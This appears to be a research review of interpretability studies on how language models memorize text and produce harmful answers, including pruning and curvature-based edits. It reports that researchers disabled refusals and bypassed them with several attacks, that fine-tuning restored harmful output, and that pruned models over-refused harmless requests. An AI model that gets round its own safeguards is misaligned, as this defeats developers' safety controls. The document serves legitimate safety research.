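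### What happens when researchers remove attention heads

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested how much recitation depends on attention heads that a model can otherwise do without. They attached an on-off switch to each head and trained the switches while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training objective favored turning heads off but penalized any loss of accuracy on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They did not use the memorized passages to train the switches.

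The table shows how many passages each model could still recite exactly for 32 tokens, given a 32-token prefix. It also shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). As a control, the researchers removed the same number of heads at random.

| Model | Heads removed | Passages recited: full model | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed | Perplexity: full model | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
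|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

Removing the chosen heads cut recitation by 82–91% and slightly improved the models' prediction of Wikipedia text. Removing heads at random cut recitation by a similar amount but badly damaged prediction. Exact recitation is therefore easy to disrupt, and the chosen heads differ from random ones in that the models could predict Wikipedia text well without them.

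The researchers repeated the procedure with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and removed a smaller and different set of heads. Recitation fell by 64–80%, while accuracy on the test changed by at most about half a percentage point. Since removing different sets of heads had similar effects, recitation probably depends on many heads.

How much pruning harms language modelling is less certain than the table suggests. The study reports each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to choose its heads, although on separate text. Perplexity may have improved because the switches adapted the model to Wikipedia while making it worse at something else. The study did not test factual recall, long documents or the ability to compose particular kinds of text. The control may also contain a reporting error, because the recitation counts for GPT-2 XL after random removal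 are identical in the two experiments, which removed different numbers of heads.

Pruning also reduced the models' confidence. When the full Pythia 2.8B continued a memorized passage, the average gap between its top two scores corresponded to odds of about 6,600 to 1 in favour of the top token. After pruning, the odds were about 37 to 1. On non-memorized text, they fell only from about 7 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The larger drop on memorized passages may not be specific to memorization, because the odds on those passages started much higher. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that they did not compare them with new text that was equally predictable.

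### Attention or MLP layers

The pruning results could suggest that attention heads store memorized passages. An older view is that the MLPs store them. On this view, an MLP works like a key-value table. When the incoming activations contain a pattern that matches a key, the MLP adds the associated value to the residual stream.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a Pythia model with 160 million parameters could memorize text by changing only its MLPs or only its attention heads. They froze the attention heads after ordinary training and trained only the MLPs on new texts. When a text appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model memorized about 40 tokens on average, roughly 80% of what a fully trainable copy memorized. When a text appeared once in every 50,000 examples, training only the MLPs or only the attention heads was not enough for the model to memorize it.

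The paper concludes that MLPs are strictly necessary for verbatim memorization, while a model can largely reuse attention patterns it learned from other text. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the MLPs, because they contain 35% of this model's weights and the attention heads contain 17%.

The frozen heads still moved information from the prefix to later positions, but they could not learn anything new about the inserted text. The difference between freezing heads and removing them may explain much of the disagreement with the pruning study. If an MLP stores part of a passage but needs an attention head to deliver the cue, removing the head will stop the recitation even though the stored information is intact. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro themselves say that the MLPs may retain a memorization signal after pruning.

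Researchers also disagree about which layers matter. Stoehr and colleagues used gradients in GPT-Neo to trace memorization to the lower layers. Dentan and colleagues found that lower-layer attention was distinctive for guessed passages, whereas recalled passages stood out in the last layers, where tokens attended to their near neighbours. They suggest that the GPT-Neo study had mostly examined guessing, since 54% of its samples were code, which has a rigid syntax.

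That cannot be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive passages and still found that the lower layers were the most involved. They could also stop recitation by changing a small set of weights, mostly in the lower attention and MLP layers.

The type of measurement probably explains more. Gradient methods find weights that affect the model's error on a passage, while the attention classifier finds patterns that distinguish one class of text from another. A passage could depend on weights in the lower layers and still produce its most distinctive attention patterns near the output. Applying both methods to the same passages in the same model would test this directly.

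When Chen and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time, a small group proved important for reciting most types of text. The layers containing these heads were similar within a model family but differed between families, so the location of an important head in GPT-Neo is a poor guide to where to monitor a model from another family.

### Whether memorized answers bypass general computation

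When a model recites ordinary prose, it is hard to tell whether it is also working out what it would otherwise have written. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) made recitation distinguishable from calculation by training small transformers on arithmetic with some wrong answers. In the training data, 5% of the four-digit additions had false totals, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143, which a model could reproduce only by memorizing them.

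Early in training, the model gave the correct totals even for sums whose training examples were wrong. It later memorized the false totals but could still add new numbers correctly. The researchers converted each layer's activations directly into token predictions to see how the answer changed between layers. For the memorized sums, the next-to-last layer predicted the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the false one about 10% of the time. The last layer predicted the false digit almost every time. The model apparently started to work out the correct answer, then replaced it with the memorized one.

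To test whether memorization used the general calculation or ran independently alongside it, the researchers used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model must first identify Adam's mentor to answer a new question of this kind, but it could memorize a false answer without doing so. When the researchers removed the information that identified the mentor from the model's activations, its recall of false answers became substantially worse, and its ability to answer new questions correctly declined more. The components that the model used for general reasoning were also largely a subset of those it used for memorized answers.

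Memorized answers seem to depend on the model's general method of addition more than that method depends on them. In the addition model, researchers replaced the activations of the upper MLP layers with activations from an earlier version that had not yet memorized the false totals. This sharply weakened the memorized answers' influence but barely affected new sums. The memorized answers seemed to be stored as small exceptions to patterns that the MLPs already used for addition. One neuron, for example, normally responded strongly to totals between 7,000 and 9,000, but for a memorized sum whose true total was 7,564, its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18.

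These findings are evidence against a complete bypass, at least in small models trained from scratch. They apply less readily to memorized passages, because the analysis covered only the first token of each answer. The false totals also contradicted a rule the model had learned, while a memorized manifesto need not contradict anything the model has learned about language.

### What a separate route could mean

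Recitation may use the model's general language computation plus some passage-specific changes, many of them perhaps in the MLPs. This is more plausible than a fully separate route, with its own components from the prefix to the output, because in the transplant experiments weights that had never been trained on a passage could help produce it. If recitation works this way, removing the passage-specific changes would stop it and leave composition mostly intact, while damaging the shared parts would impair both.

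If recitation relies on the abilities that a model uses to compose text, an intervention could impair recitation but not composition, while the reverse would be more surprising. A double dissociation would be stronger evidence for separate routes. It would require one intervention that impairs only recitation and another that impairs only composition. Methods that edit weights according to the curvature of the model's error attempt the first of these.

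Scoring only exact copies can make damage to a model seem to destroy recitation but spare composition, even if it affected both equally. Suppose a damaged model has a 95% chance of getting each token of a memorized passage right. If errors are independent, it will recite only 0.95³², or about 19%, of 32-token passages without a mistake. A newly composed paragraph with a few altered words could still be fluent and just as harmful. Counting near-verbatim copies, or comparing the probability of each token, would reduce this problem.

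Recitation and composition might also use the same components in different ways. In the unpruned models that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro examined, attention heads put almost all their attention on a single token 1.4 to 1.8 times as often for memorized passages as for other passages. When Chen and colleagues added random noise near the input, the activations for memorized text recovered less well than those for other text. Differences like these might help a monitor recognize recitation, even if they don't give developers a distinct component to remove.

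The role of the middle layers may matter most for harmful text. If abstract features of a prefix trigger the recitation of an extremist tract, some of those features may represent the tract's subject or hostility, and a harm probe could detect them. But the triggering features may not include any that represent the passage's harmful content, and Huang and colleagues did not test what the triggering states in their models represented about harm.

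## Separating recitation from other abilities by loss curvature

If an edit to a model's weights stopped it from reciting but left its other abilities intact, recitation would have to depend on something those abilities don't need. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, tried to make such an edit in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Their edit removed most recitation from OLMo 2 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and left its logical reasoning almost unchanged. It also made the model noticeably worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, so the separation was only partial.

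### Sharp and flat directions

A model's loss measures its prediction error and is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Loss curvature describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. It depends on the direction of the move, meaning the particular combination of changes to many weights at once. In a trained model the slope is close to zero, so a small step of size ε in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hε². A step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.5 in a sharp direction with curvature 100, but by only about 0.005 in a flat direction with curvature 1.

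Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example tends to curve sharply as the model's weights change. The model relies on precise settings of some weights to reproduce the example, so a small change to them can stop it from doing so. Its predictions of text from general patterns are less sensitive to such changes. *TACO* (2026) similarly found much higher curvature for memorized images late in generation in image generators, though it mapped curvature across the image rather than the weights.

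Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over a large sample of text, which reverses the relationship between memorization and curvature. Suppose a model has memorized one passage out of 1,000. That passage has a curvature of 100 in the direction needed to recite it, and the other 999 have none, so the average is 0.1. A direction that supports ordinary grammar might have a curvature of only 1, but it has that curvature on every passage, so its average is also 1. On average, the recitation direction is therefore ten times flatter than the grammar direction.

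The argument requires different memorized passages to rely on different directions. Eichin and colleagues found some support for this in Pythia, where the gradients of memorized passages lined up closely with the training updates from those same passages. Averaging dilutes these passage-specific directions. Merullo and colleagues say that the directions largely cancel out, which is less accurate because their measure of curvature is never negative.

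### How the edit works

The full matrix of a large model's curvatures, the Hessian, is too big to calculate directly because it has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for 7 billion weights. Merullo and colleagues instead used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an older method that handles each weight matrix separately and needs only two much smaller matrices for each.

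They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For each MLP weight matrix W, they recorded the activations a that entered it and the gradients g at its output, which show how the loss would respond if the output changed slightly. They then averaged these over the sample:

A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

curvature of W ≈ G ⊗ A

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A is the activation covariance, whose eigenvectors v are independent patterns in the input. Each eigenvalue μ is the average strength of one pattern. G is the gradient covariance, whose eigenvectors u are patterns in the output. Each eigenvalue λ is the sensitivity of the loss to one of them. *AI Engram* (2026) explains that K-FAC assumes layers do not interact and a layer's activations are independent of its gradients.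 Neither assumption is strictly true of a transformer.

Each pair of an output pattern uᵢ and an input pattern vⱼ defines one component of W, which detects vⱼ in the input and adds uᵢ to the output. The coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ is the amount of that component in W. The pair's curvature mass is the product of its eigenvalues:

Πᵢⱼ = λᵢμⱼ

A component has a large mass if its input pattern is strong across the sample and the loss is sensitive to its output. The edit ranks the components by mass and keeps the largest ones until their combined mass reaches a chosen fraction ρ of the total. It then sets the coefficients of the other components to zero and rebuilds W from those it kept.

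For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix has a G with eigenvalues 4 and 1 and an A with eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four masses are 4 × 3 = 12, 4 × 1 = 4, 1 × 3 = 3 and 1 × 1 = 1, which add up to 20. With ρ = 0.6, the edit must keep 60% of the curvature mass, which is 12, so it keeps only the first pair and discards three quarters of the components. If the four coefficients were 2, 5, 1 and 3, in the same order, they would become 2, 0, 0 and 0.

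In this example the edit also discards the largest coefficient, because the ranking doesn't account for how much of each component W contains. Under the same quadratic approximation, removing a component raises the loss by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², so removing the second pair would raise it more (50) than removing the first (24). A reproduction project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, proposes ranking components by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² for comparison, but it has published no results.

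### How much recitation the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues got their best results on OLMo 2 7B by editing two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 (of 32), with ρ = 0.6. They tested the edited model on two sets of text that the original could complete exactly. The first was 1,000 passages from Dolma, half of them set aside for testing. The second was 512 historical quotations, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each.

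For the Dolma passages, the paper lists a 64-token prefix and a 48-token suffix in two places, and the reverse in a third. The first version is probably correct, because the appendix describes checking the model's prediction at each of the 48 suffix positions.

Merullo and colleagues compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. BalancedSubnet trains an on-off mask over individual MLP weights to raise the loss on a forget set of memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks a matrix's components by size alone, without using any text. The "near" columns count outputs at least 75% similar to the original, including exact copies.

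| OLMo 2 7B | Dolma, exact | Dolma, near | Quotations, exact | Quotations, near | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 8.8% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 11.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |

The difference is clearest on the quotations, which BalancedSubnet had never trained on. The model still recited 60.0% of them exactly after BalancedSubnet, compared with 16.1% after the K-FAC edit. The components that the K-FAC edit removed therefore matter for memorized text in general, not only for the kind of passage used to tune it. The quotations are also the safer test because descriptions of the Dolma test passages conflict. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer for the paper, says both methods had trained on those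 passages, whereas the paper's appendix says they were held out.

On the Dolma passages, the average edit distance between the edited model's output and the true suffix was 70% of the suffix's length, so a few wrong tokens per passage cannot explain the drop in exact recitation. The edit also damaged ordinary prediction, raising perplexity by 20%.

The SVD edit used no information about the loss, yet it did almost as well as the K-FAC edit on the 7B model, which weakens the case for curvature as the explanation. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest components may happen to lie along high-curvature directions, but they did not test this directly. The K-FAC edit had a clearer lead on the 1B model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations exactly after that edit, compared with 39.6% after the SVD edit and 57.0% after BalancedSubnet. BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity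 of the three on that model.

When given memorized prefixes, the BalancedSubnet model often wrote "measure measure measure", while the K-FAC model usually wrote something fluent. For example, the original model completed a Bible verse with "the wedding was furnished with guests". The K-FAC model wrote that "the wedding hall was filled with guests", which keeps the meaning but not that version's wording.

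Merullo and colleagues also edited image classifiers trained with random labels on 10% of the images. Recall of the false labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share of those images given their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifiers apparently still had the ability to classify the mislabeled images correctly, but the memorized labels had been overriding it, much as Du and colleagues found with false totals in small addition models.

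### What else the model lost

The language model did not improve in the same way. The next table gives its score on several tests before and after each edit, with the share of the original score in brackets.

| Test | Unedited | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4 | 81.2 (106%) | 75.6 (99%) |
| OpenBookQA, relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 (101%) | 88.4 (100%) |
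| TriviaQA, source article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 (95%) | 70.8 (93%) |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 (83%) | 76.6 (98%) |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 (74%) | 77.9 (97%) |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 (66%) | 61.0 (90%) |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 (40%) | 27.2 (93%) |

Merullo and colleagues report that after the K-FAC edit, the model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, 74–86% on facts it had to recall without a source, and 66–74% on arithmetic. These ranges cover the benchmarks they chose for their main comparison. The score for multi-step arithmetic, which appears only in the appendix, fell well below the arithmetic range.

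In one GSM8K problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. It could still reason through the problem but had lost some ability to calculate. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, the edited model's mathematics score fell by about a third, but it did no worse than the original on computer science questions.

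The gain in logic is less convincing. Merullo and colleagues present one Boolean problem, "False or not (True) and False", as an example of improved reasoning. The original model changed the "and" to "or" and gave the wrong answer, while the edited model kept the "and" and gave the right one. But both models wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as True. The edited model's answer was still right because anything joined to False by "and" is False. The example is weak evidence of better reasoning, although the higher score on such problems shows that the edit did little harm.

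Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It changed by a few points at most on questions about a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on questions about a company's chief executive. Merullo and colleagues had no direct count of how often each fact occurred in training, so they ranked the types of fact by an indirect measure from an older OLMo model. Still, the averaging argument predicts this result, because few examples depend on a rare fact and the weights behind it therefore look flat.

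### Why a scale fits better than two systems

Removing the weights associated with recitation eliminated nearly all exact recitation, lowered scores on facts and arithmetic by smaller amounts, and barely affected logic, so recitation and other abilities do not use entirely separate weights.

Activations at the input to the layer 22 MLP showed the same pattern. The flattest half of the components responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text. The 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text, and the bands in between fell in order between these two extremes. Every band responded to both kinds of text, so none served only recitation. Activations from simple sums looked more like those from memorized text, while activations from OpenBookQA looked more like those from ordinary text. How strongly a task used the flat components roughly predicted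 how much its performance would drop.

The activations and the results on plain two-digit sums together make a graded scale a better description of OLMo than two separate systems, at least for the layers that Merullo and colleagues edited. The edited model got much worse at these sums, which involve hardly any reasoning about a situation. The gradient in test scores alone could have come from two systems if each task drew on both in different proportions. A word problem, for instance, requires both understanding the situation and calculating exactly.

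Two abilities can be close together on the scale without using the same weights. For example, BalancedSubnet cut exact recitation of the Dolma passages to 6.0% but kept 90% of the GSM8K score and almost all of the factual recall, so a developer can remove particular passages without losing much arithmetic. It is unclear whether anyone can remove recitation in general with so little loss of other abilities, because BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations intact.

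Some researchers describe a two-way division in a model's activations. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that a single direction in the activations can separate reasoning questions from factual recall, and examines whether further training changes that direction. Inputs can fall anywhere along such a direction, so the difference could be a matter of degree, and the separation does not imply that different weights process the two kinds of question.

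*CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine new edits to flat, low-curvature directions, so that they do little damage to the model's other abilities. The drops in OLMo's performance suggest that developers who use this approach should test rare facts and arithmetic separately, because damage to them may barely affect the average loss.

### Replications and limits

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest replication, in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using models small enough to calculate each layer's curvature exactly, without K-FAC. In one experiment, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels to an image classifier's training data. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions of the first layer, the classifier was almost as accurate as before on real images but recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images.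 They found no separation in the last layer.

Merullo and colleagues also trained a classifier on real images, 10% of which were mislabelled. When they edited one late layer, the edit separated memorized from general knowledge well if they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, and less well if they included the mislabelled ones. When they edited all layers together, including the mislabelled images made the separation fail. A developer would have trouble excluding all memorized text when measuring a language model's curvature, although Merullo and colleagues got strong results without doing so.

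Another experiment used a three-block transformer that had memorized its training tasks, each of which was to infer a different linear equation from examples. Editing the second block's MLP made the model better at new tasks and worse at the memorized ones, and recovered about half of the general ability the model had lost through overtraining. The same edit to that block's attention layer only made the model worse. This supports editing MLPs in OLMo, but recitation may still depend on attention, since Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suppressed it by removing attention heads.

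Bernstein and colleagues also analyzed a simple linear model in which some inputs carry useful information and others let the model memorize wrong labels. Removing flat directions discards memorized errors, but also discards useful features too weak to stand out from the noise. Removing some directions therefore helps when many labels are wrong, but the model does best with every direction kept when few are. That could be why the edit improved image classifiers with 10% false labels but raised OLMo's perplexity. The weak but useful features in a language model might include rare facts and exact arithmetic.

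No independent team appears to have published a replication in a language model. In *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, omrifahn plans to repeat the 1B experiment but has to guess which layers to edit, because Merullo and colleagues do not name them. Merullo and colleagues tested only OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, both far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Their method needs no labels to measure curvature, but they chose the layers and ρ by checking which settings best suppressed known memorized passages, so a developer without a list of such passages would not know where to edit.

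Greedy decoding may also overstate how thorough the edit is. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a different edit on OLMo-7B by generating 21 outputs per passage with a mix of greedy decoding, beam search and sampling. Their method changes the output weights of a few MLP neurons for each passage. With at most five such changes per passage, 24.45% of the passages were still recoverable in at least one output. Merullo and colleagues did not run a comparable test, and they do not claim to have erased the memorized text.

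They also did not test recited or composed harmful text. A new paragraph of abuse depends mostly on fluency and common associations, so a model might still be able to write one after the edit. Usable instructions for making a nerve agent require exact quantities and rare facts, so the edit might impair a model's ability to write them even when it isn't reciting. If so, toxic and hazardous text would fall at different points on the scale. Researchers have looked for the weights behind harmful answers by pruning weights instead of ranking them by curvature, so their results do not show where those answers fall on the scale.

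## How a model composes harmful answers of its own

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that a model needs for harmful answers but not for harmless ones. They set selected weights to zero, which is called pruning, and measured what the model could no longer do. They tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have about 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Pruning 0.0005–0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers and did much less damage to other abilities.

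The researchers did not compare the harmful answers with training data. The model probably composed most of them, since they responded to specific requests, but some may have contained recited passages.

### How the method chooses weights

For each model, Orgad and colleagues collected answers to 412 harmful requests from a copy whose refusals they had disabled. They then estimated how much each weight in the original model contributed to those answers. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability:

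L = −log p(answer | request)

A weight's score is its value times the gradient of this loss, averaged over the examples:

score = W × ∂L/∂W

Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.4. Its score is 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −0.5, so the loss changes by about (−0.4) × (−0.5) = +0.2. With natural logarithms, that makes the harmful answer about 18% less likely. So a weight with a negative score helps produce the answer. If the gradient were +0.4, zeroing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely, so the method never prunes weights with positive scores.

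The score is an estimate because it assumes that the loss changes in a straight line as a weight is reduced to zero, and it considers each weight separately. It uses slope, whereas Merullo and colleagues used curvature. A trained model's loss has almost no slope on average over its training text, but it can have a clear slope on harmful answers, which alignment training has made less likely.

Some weights that support harmful answers also support everything else. To protect those, the researchers ranked the weights again using harmless instructions and answers. They ignored the sign this time, since a weight with a large effect in either direction might matter. They then took the set difference:

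pruned weights = top fraction q for harmful answers − top fraction p for harmless answers

For Llama, the method selected the 0.004% of weights that scored highest for harmful answers (q) and protected 0.07% of weights from pruning (p). If it pruned no more than about 0.001% in the end, most of the selected weights must also have been protected. Llama therefore seems to write harmful answers largely with weights that it also uses for harmless ones, and the method prunes only the remainder.

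### How much harmful output pruning removed

The main tests used new requests for both toxic and hazardous text, including hate speech, adult content, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. An automated classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, with high scores for answers that complied and gave specific, relevant detail. The researchers used eight methods to get past refusals, because a refusal would hide what a model can write.

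The table shows scores from a demanding test in which the models had largely lost the ability to refuse. The validation requests came from the same collection as the 412 requests used to produce the scores.

| Model | Validation requests, unpruned | Validation requests, pruned | New requests, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

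The unpruned Llama scored 0.67 on the new requests, so pruning roughly halved its score. Qwen2.5-32B still gave many harmful answers after pruning. The validation results look better partly because they come from the most effective pruning setting that lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, the test of factual recall, by at most 0.05. In five further kinds of attack, pruning reduced the harm score by 32% to more than 99%, depending on the model and the attack.

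A pruned model usually refused if it still could, and otherwise often repeated a single letter or got stuck in a loop. Its answers to trivia questions remained about as coherent as before, so the pruning had not broken its general ability to write.

Two control experiments show that the choice of weights matters. Pruning an equal number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful answers or anything else. Pruning the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful answers, but by less. The researchers also tested whether their method could isolate any ability they chose by applying it to factual recall. Pruning the weights behind factual recall also reduced harmful answers roughly in proportion, so the method did not isolate that ability.

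Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not sufficient. When they kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model stopped working. The weights are also only partly necessary, since Qwen2.5-32B could still write a lot of harmful text after pruning. One attack also raised the pruned Llama's score to 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the unpruned model.

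### Side effects

Pruning lowered TriviaQA accuracy from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in Qwen2.5-14B. Across the wider set of benchmarks, instruction following dropped the most, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

The extra refusals were most obvious on harmless requests for financial advice, a subject close to ones that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of these requests before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but Qwen2.5-14B began 73.0% of its answers with an apology, which it had never done before pruning. Some of the pruned weights must therefore normally suppress refusals.

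The extra refusals suggest another interpretation of the main result. The pruned weights may help a model comply with requests it has learned to treat as doubtful, whether or not the answer would be harmful. That would explain why harmless financial questions set off refusals in Llama. It would not fully explain why models that could no longer refuse wrote nonsense, unless the weights also help keep the text coherent once the model starts to comply.

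### Weights shared across types of harm

Orgad and colleagues also chose weights to prune using only one type of harmful answer, then tested the pruned model on another type. They excluded requests that belonged to both types, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when they tested malware against privacy violations. Pruning weights chosen from malware answers still substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Most other pairings gave similar results.

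The weights chosen from two types of harm also overlapped more with each other than with the weights chosen from trivia answers, where the overlap was close to zero. Toxic and hazardous answers therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, even though a racist insult and working malware require very different knowledge. The shared weights are more likely to concern how the model responds to a forbidden request than what it knows about the subject.

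These weights do not control every kind of bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In the full paper, pruning the weights behind harmful answers only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, and the researchers had to choose a separate set of weights to reduce it consistently. These results complicate the explanation in a conference abstract of the same work, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, which attributes emergent misalignment to the concentration of harmful abilities in a few weights.

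The weights behind harmful answers are also spread widely through the network. For refusal, pruning weights in five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as pruning them everywhere. For harmful answers in Llama, the researchers had to prune weights in 16 consecutive layers, half of the model's 32. In the Qwen models, no block of up to half the layers was enough.

### How alignment training changes the separation

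Harmful answers are separable from a model's other abilities if pruning can remove most of them while leaving those abilities largely intact. Orgad and colleagues compared models at different stages of training, using TriviaQA accuracy to measure the damage to other abilities. With the drop in accuracy limited to 0.05, pruning reduced harmful answers by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but by only 47.5% in the base version, which had only been pretrained.

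OLMo-3-7B can be studied in more detail because its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. After pretraining, they trained it on selected data, extended the length of text it could handle and then gave it supervised fine-tuning. They next used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, and finished with reinforcement learning. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers that lowered the TriviaQA score by at most 0.10.

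| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Reduction when the model could refuse | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1% | not tested |
| After mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| After long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more. After DPO, it also impaired the model's ability to write harmful answers when refusal was not an option. A TriviaQA loss of 0.10 is more serious than it may seem, because the last two checkpoints started with scores of only 0.44 and 0.45. When the loss was limited to 0.05, the reductions with refusal disabled were 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 83.1% after DPO and 72.8% at the final checkpoint, so the jump at DPO remains.

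Results from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, support the same interpretation. With refusal disabled, pruning within the 0.05 limit reduced its harmful answers by only 12.2%. Instruction training alone apparently does not separate the ability to produce harmful answers from other abilities.

The Qwen base models are an exception, with reductions of about 93%, nearly as high as in their chat versions. Orgad and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data already included examples of refusal, because the base models refused or added warnings in 40–48% of their answers. That rate is weak evidence by itself, since the OLMo checkpoint after mid-training had a similar rate of 45%, yet its harmful answers were much harder to separate. The effect of pruning is stronger evidence, because it made the Qwen base models refuse more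 and that OLMo checkpoint refuse less.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training, since each checkpoint had also had more training overall than the one before. Model size matters too. Pruning could not separate harmful answers from other abilities in a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion weights, and in one with 7 billion it did so only with significant damage to other abilities. The researchers say a controlled training experiment is needed to identify the cause. Until then, results from aligned chat models are a poor guide to base models such as Pythia, the source of much of the evidence on recitation.

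### Producing harm and recognizing it

A model can use its knowledge of harm to write a harmful answer, to judge whether a request is harmful, or to explain the danger. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning the ability to write harmful answers damaged the other two. The pruned models at first refused many requests to judge or explain, so the researchers bypassed refusal to measure these abilities.

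| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

After pruning, the models mostly stopped producing harmful answers but could still recognize and explain harm. Orgad and colleagues describe these abilities as largely intact, but this overstates the result for Llama, which then called almost a third of harmless requests harmful. Pruning still affected recognition much less than production.

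Evidence for the reverse dissociation is mixed. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing the model's ability to judge requests also lowered the harm score of its answers, from 0.17 to 0.07. In Llama, the researchers found no way to remove that ability without damaging the model generally. The results therefore do not show a clean double dissociation between production and recognition.

Producing harmful answers and refusing requests appear to rely on partly separate mechanisms. Pruning models to reduce harmful answers left them refusing at least as often as before, while an edit that impaired refusal left them able to write harmful answers. The refusal edit also had side effects. After one version of it, Qwen2.5-14B fluently explained why a request to pirate software was harmful but gave the wrong reason, that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

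Pruning also left much of the underlying knowledge in place. When the researchers fine-tuned the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples, the models largely regained the ability to give harmful answers. The set was too small to have taught them the details of many different subjects, so most of those details must have survived the pruning.

The recovery was incomplete. A second language model rated how useful the fine-tuned models' answers would be to someone with bad intentions. The median rating for the unpruned models was 9 out of 10, while the pruned models had many more low ratings. Some of the pruned models' answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of harmful instructions but no usable content. The automated classifier often gave such answers nearly the same score as the originals, so it probably overstated the recovery.

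### How preference training reduces toxicity

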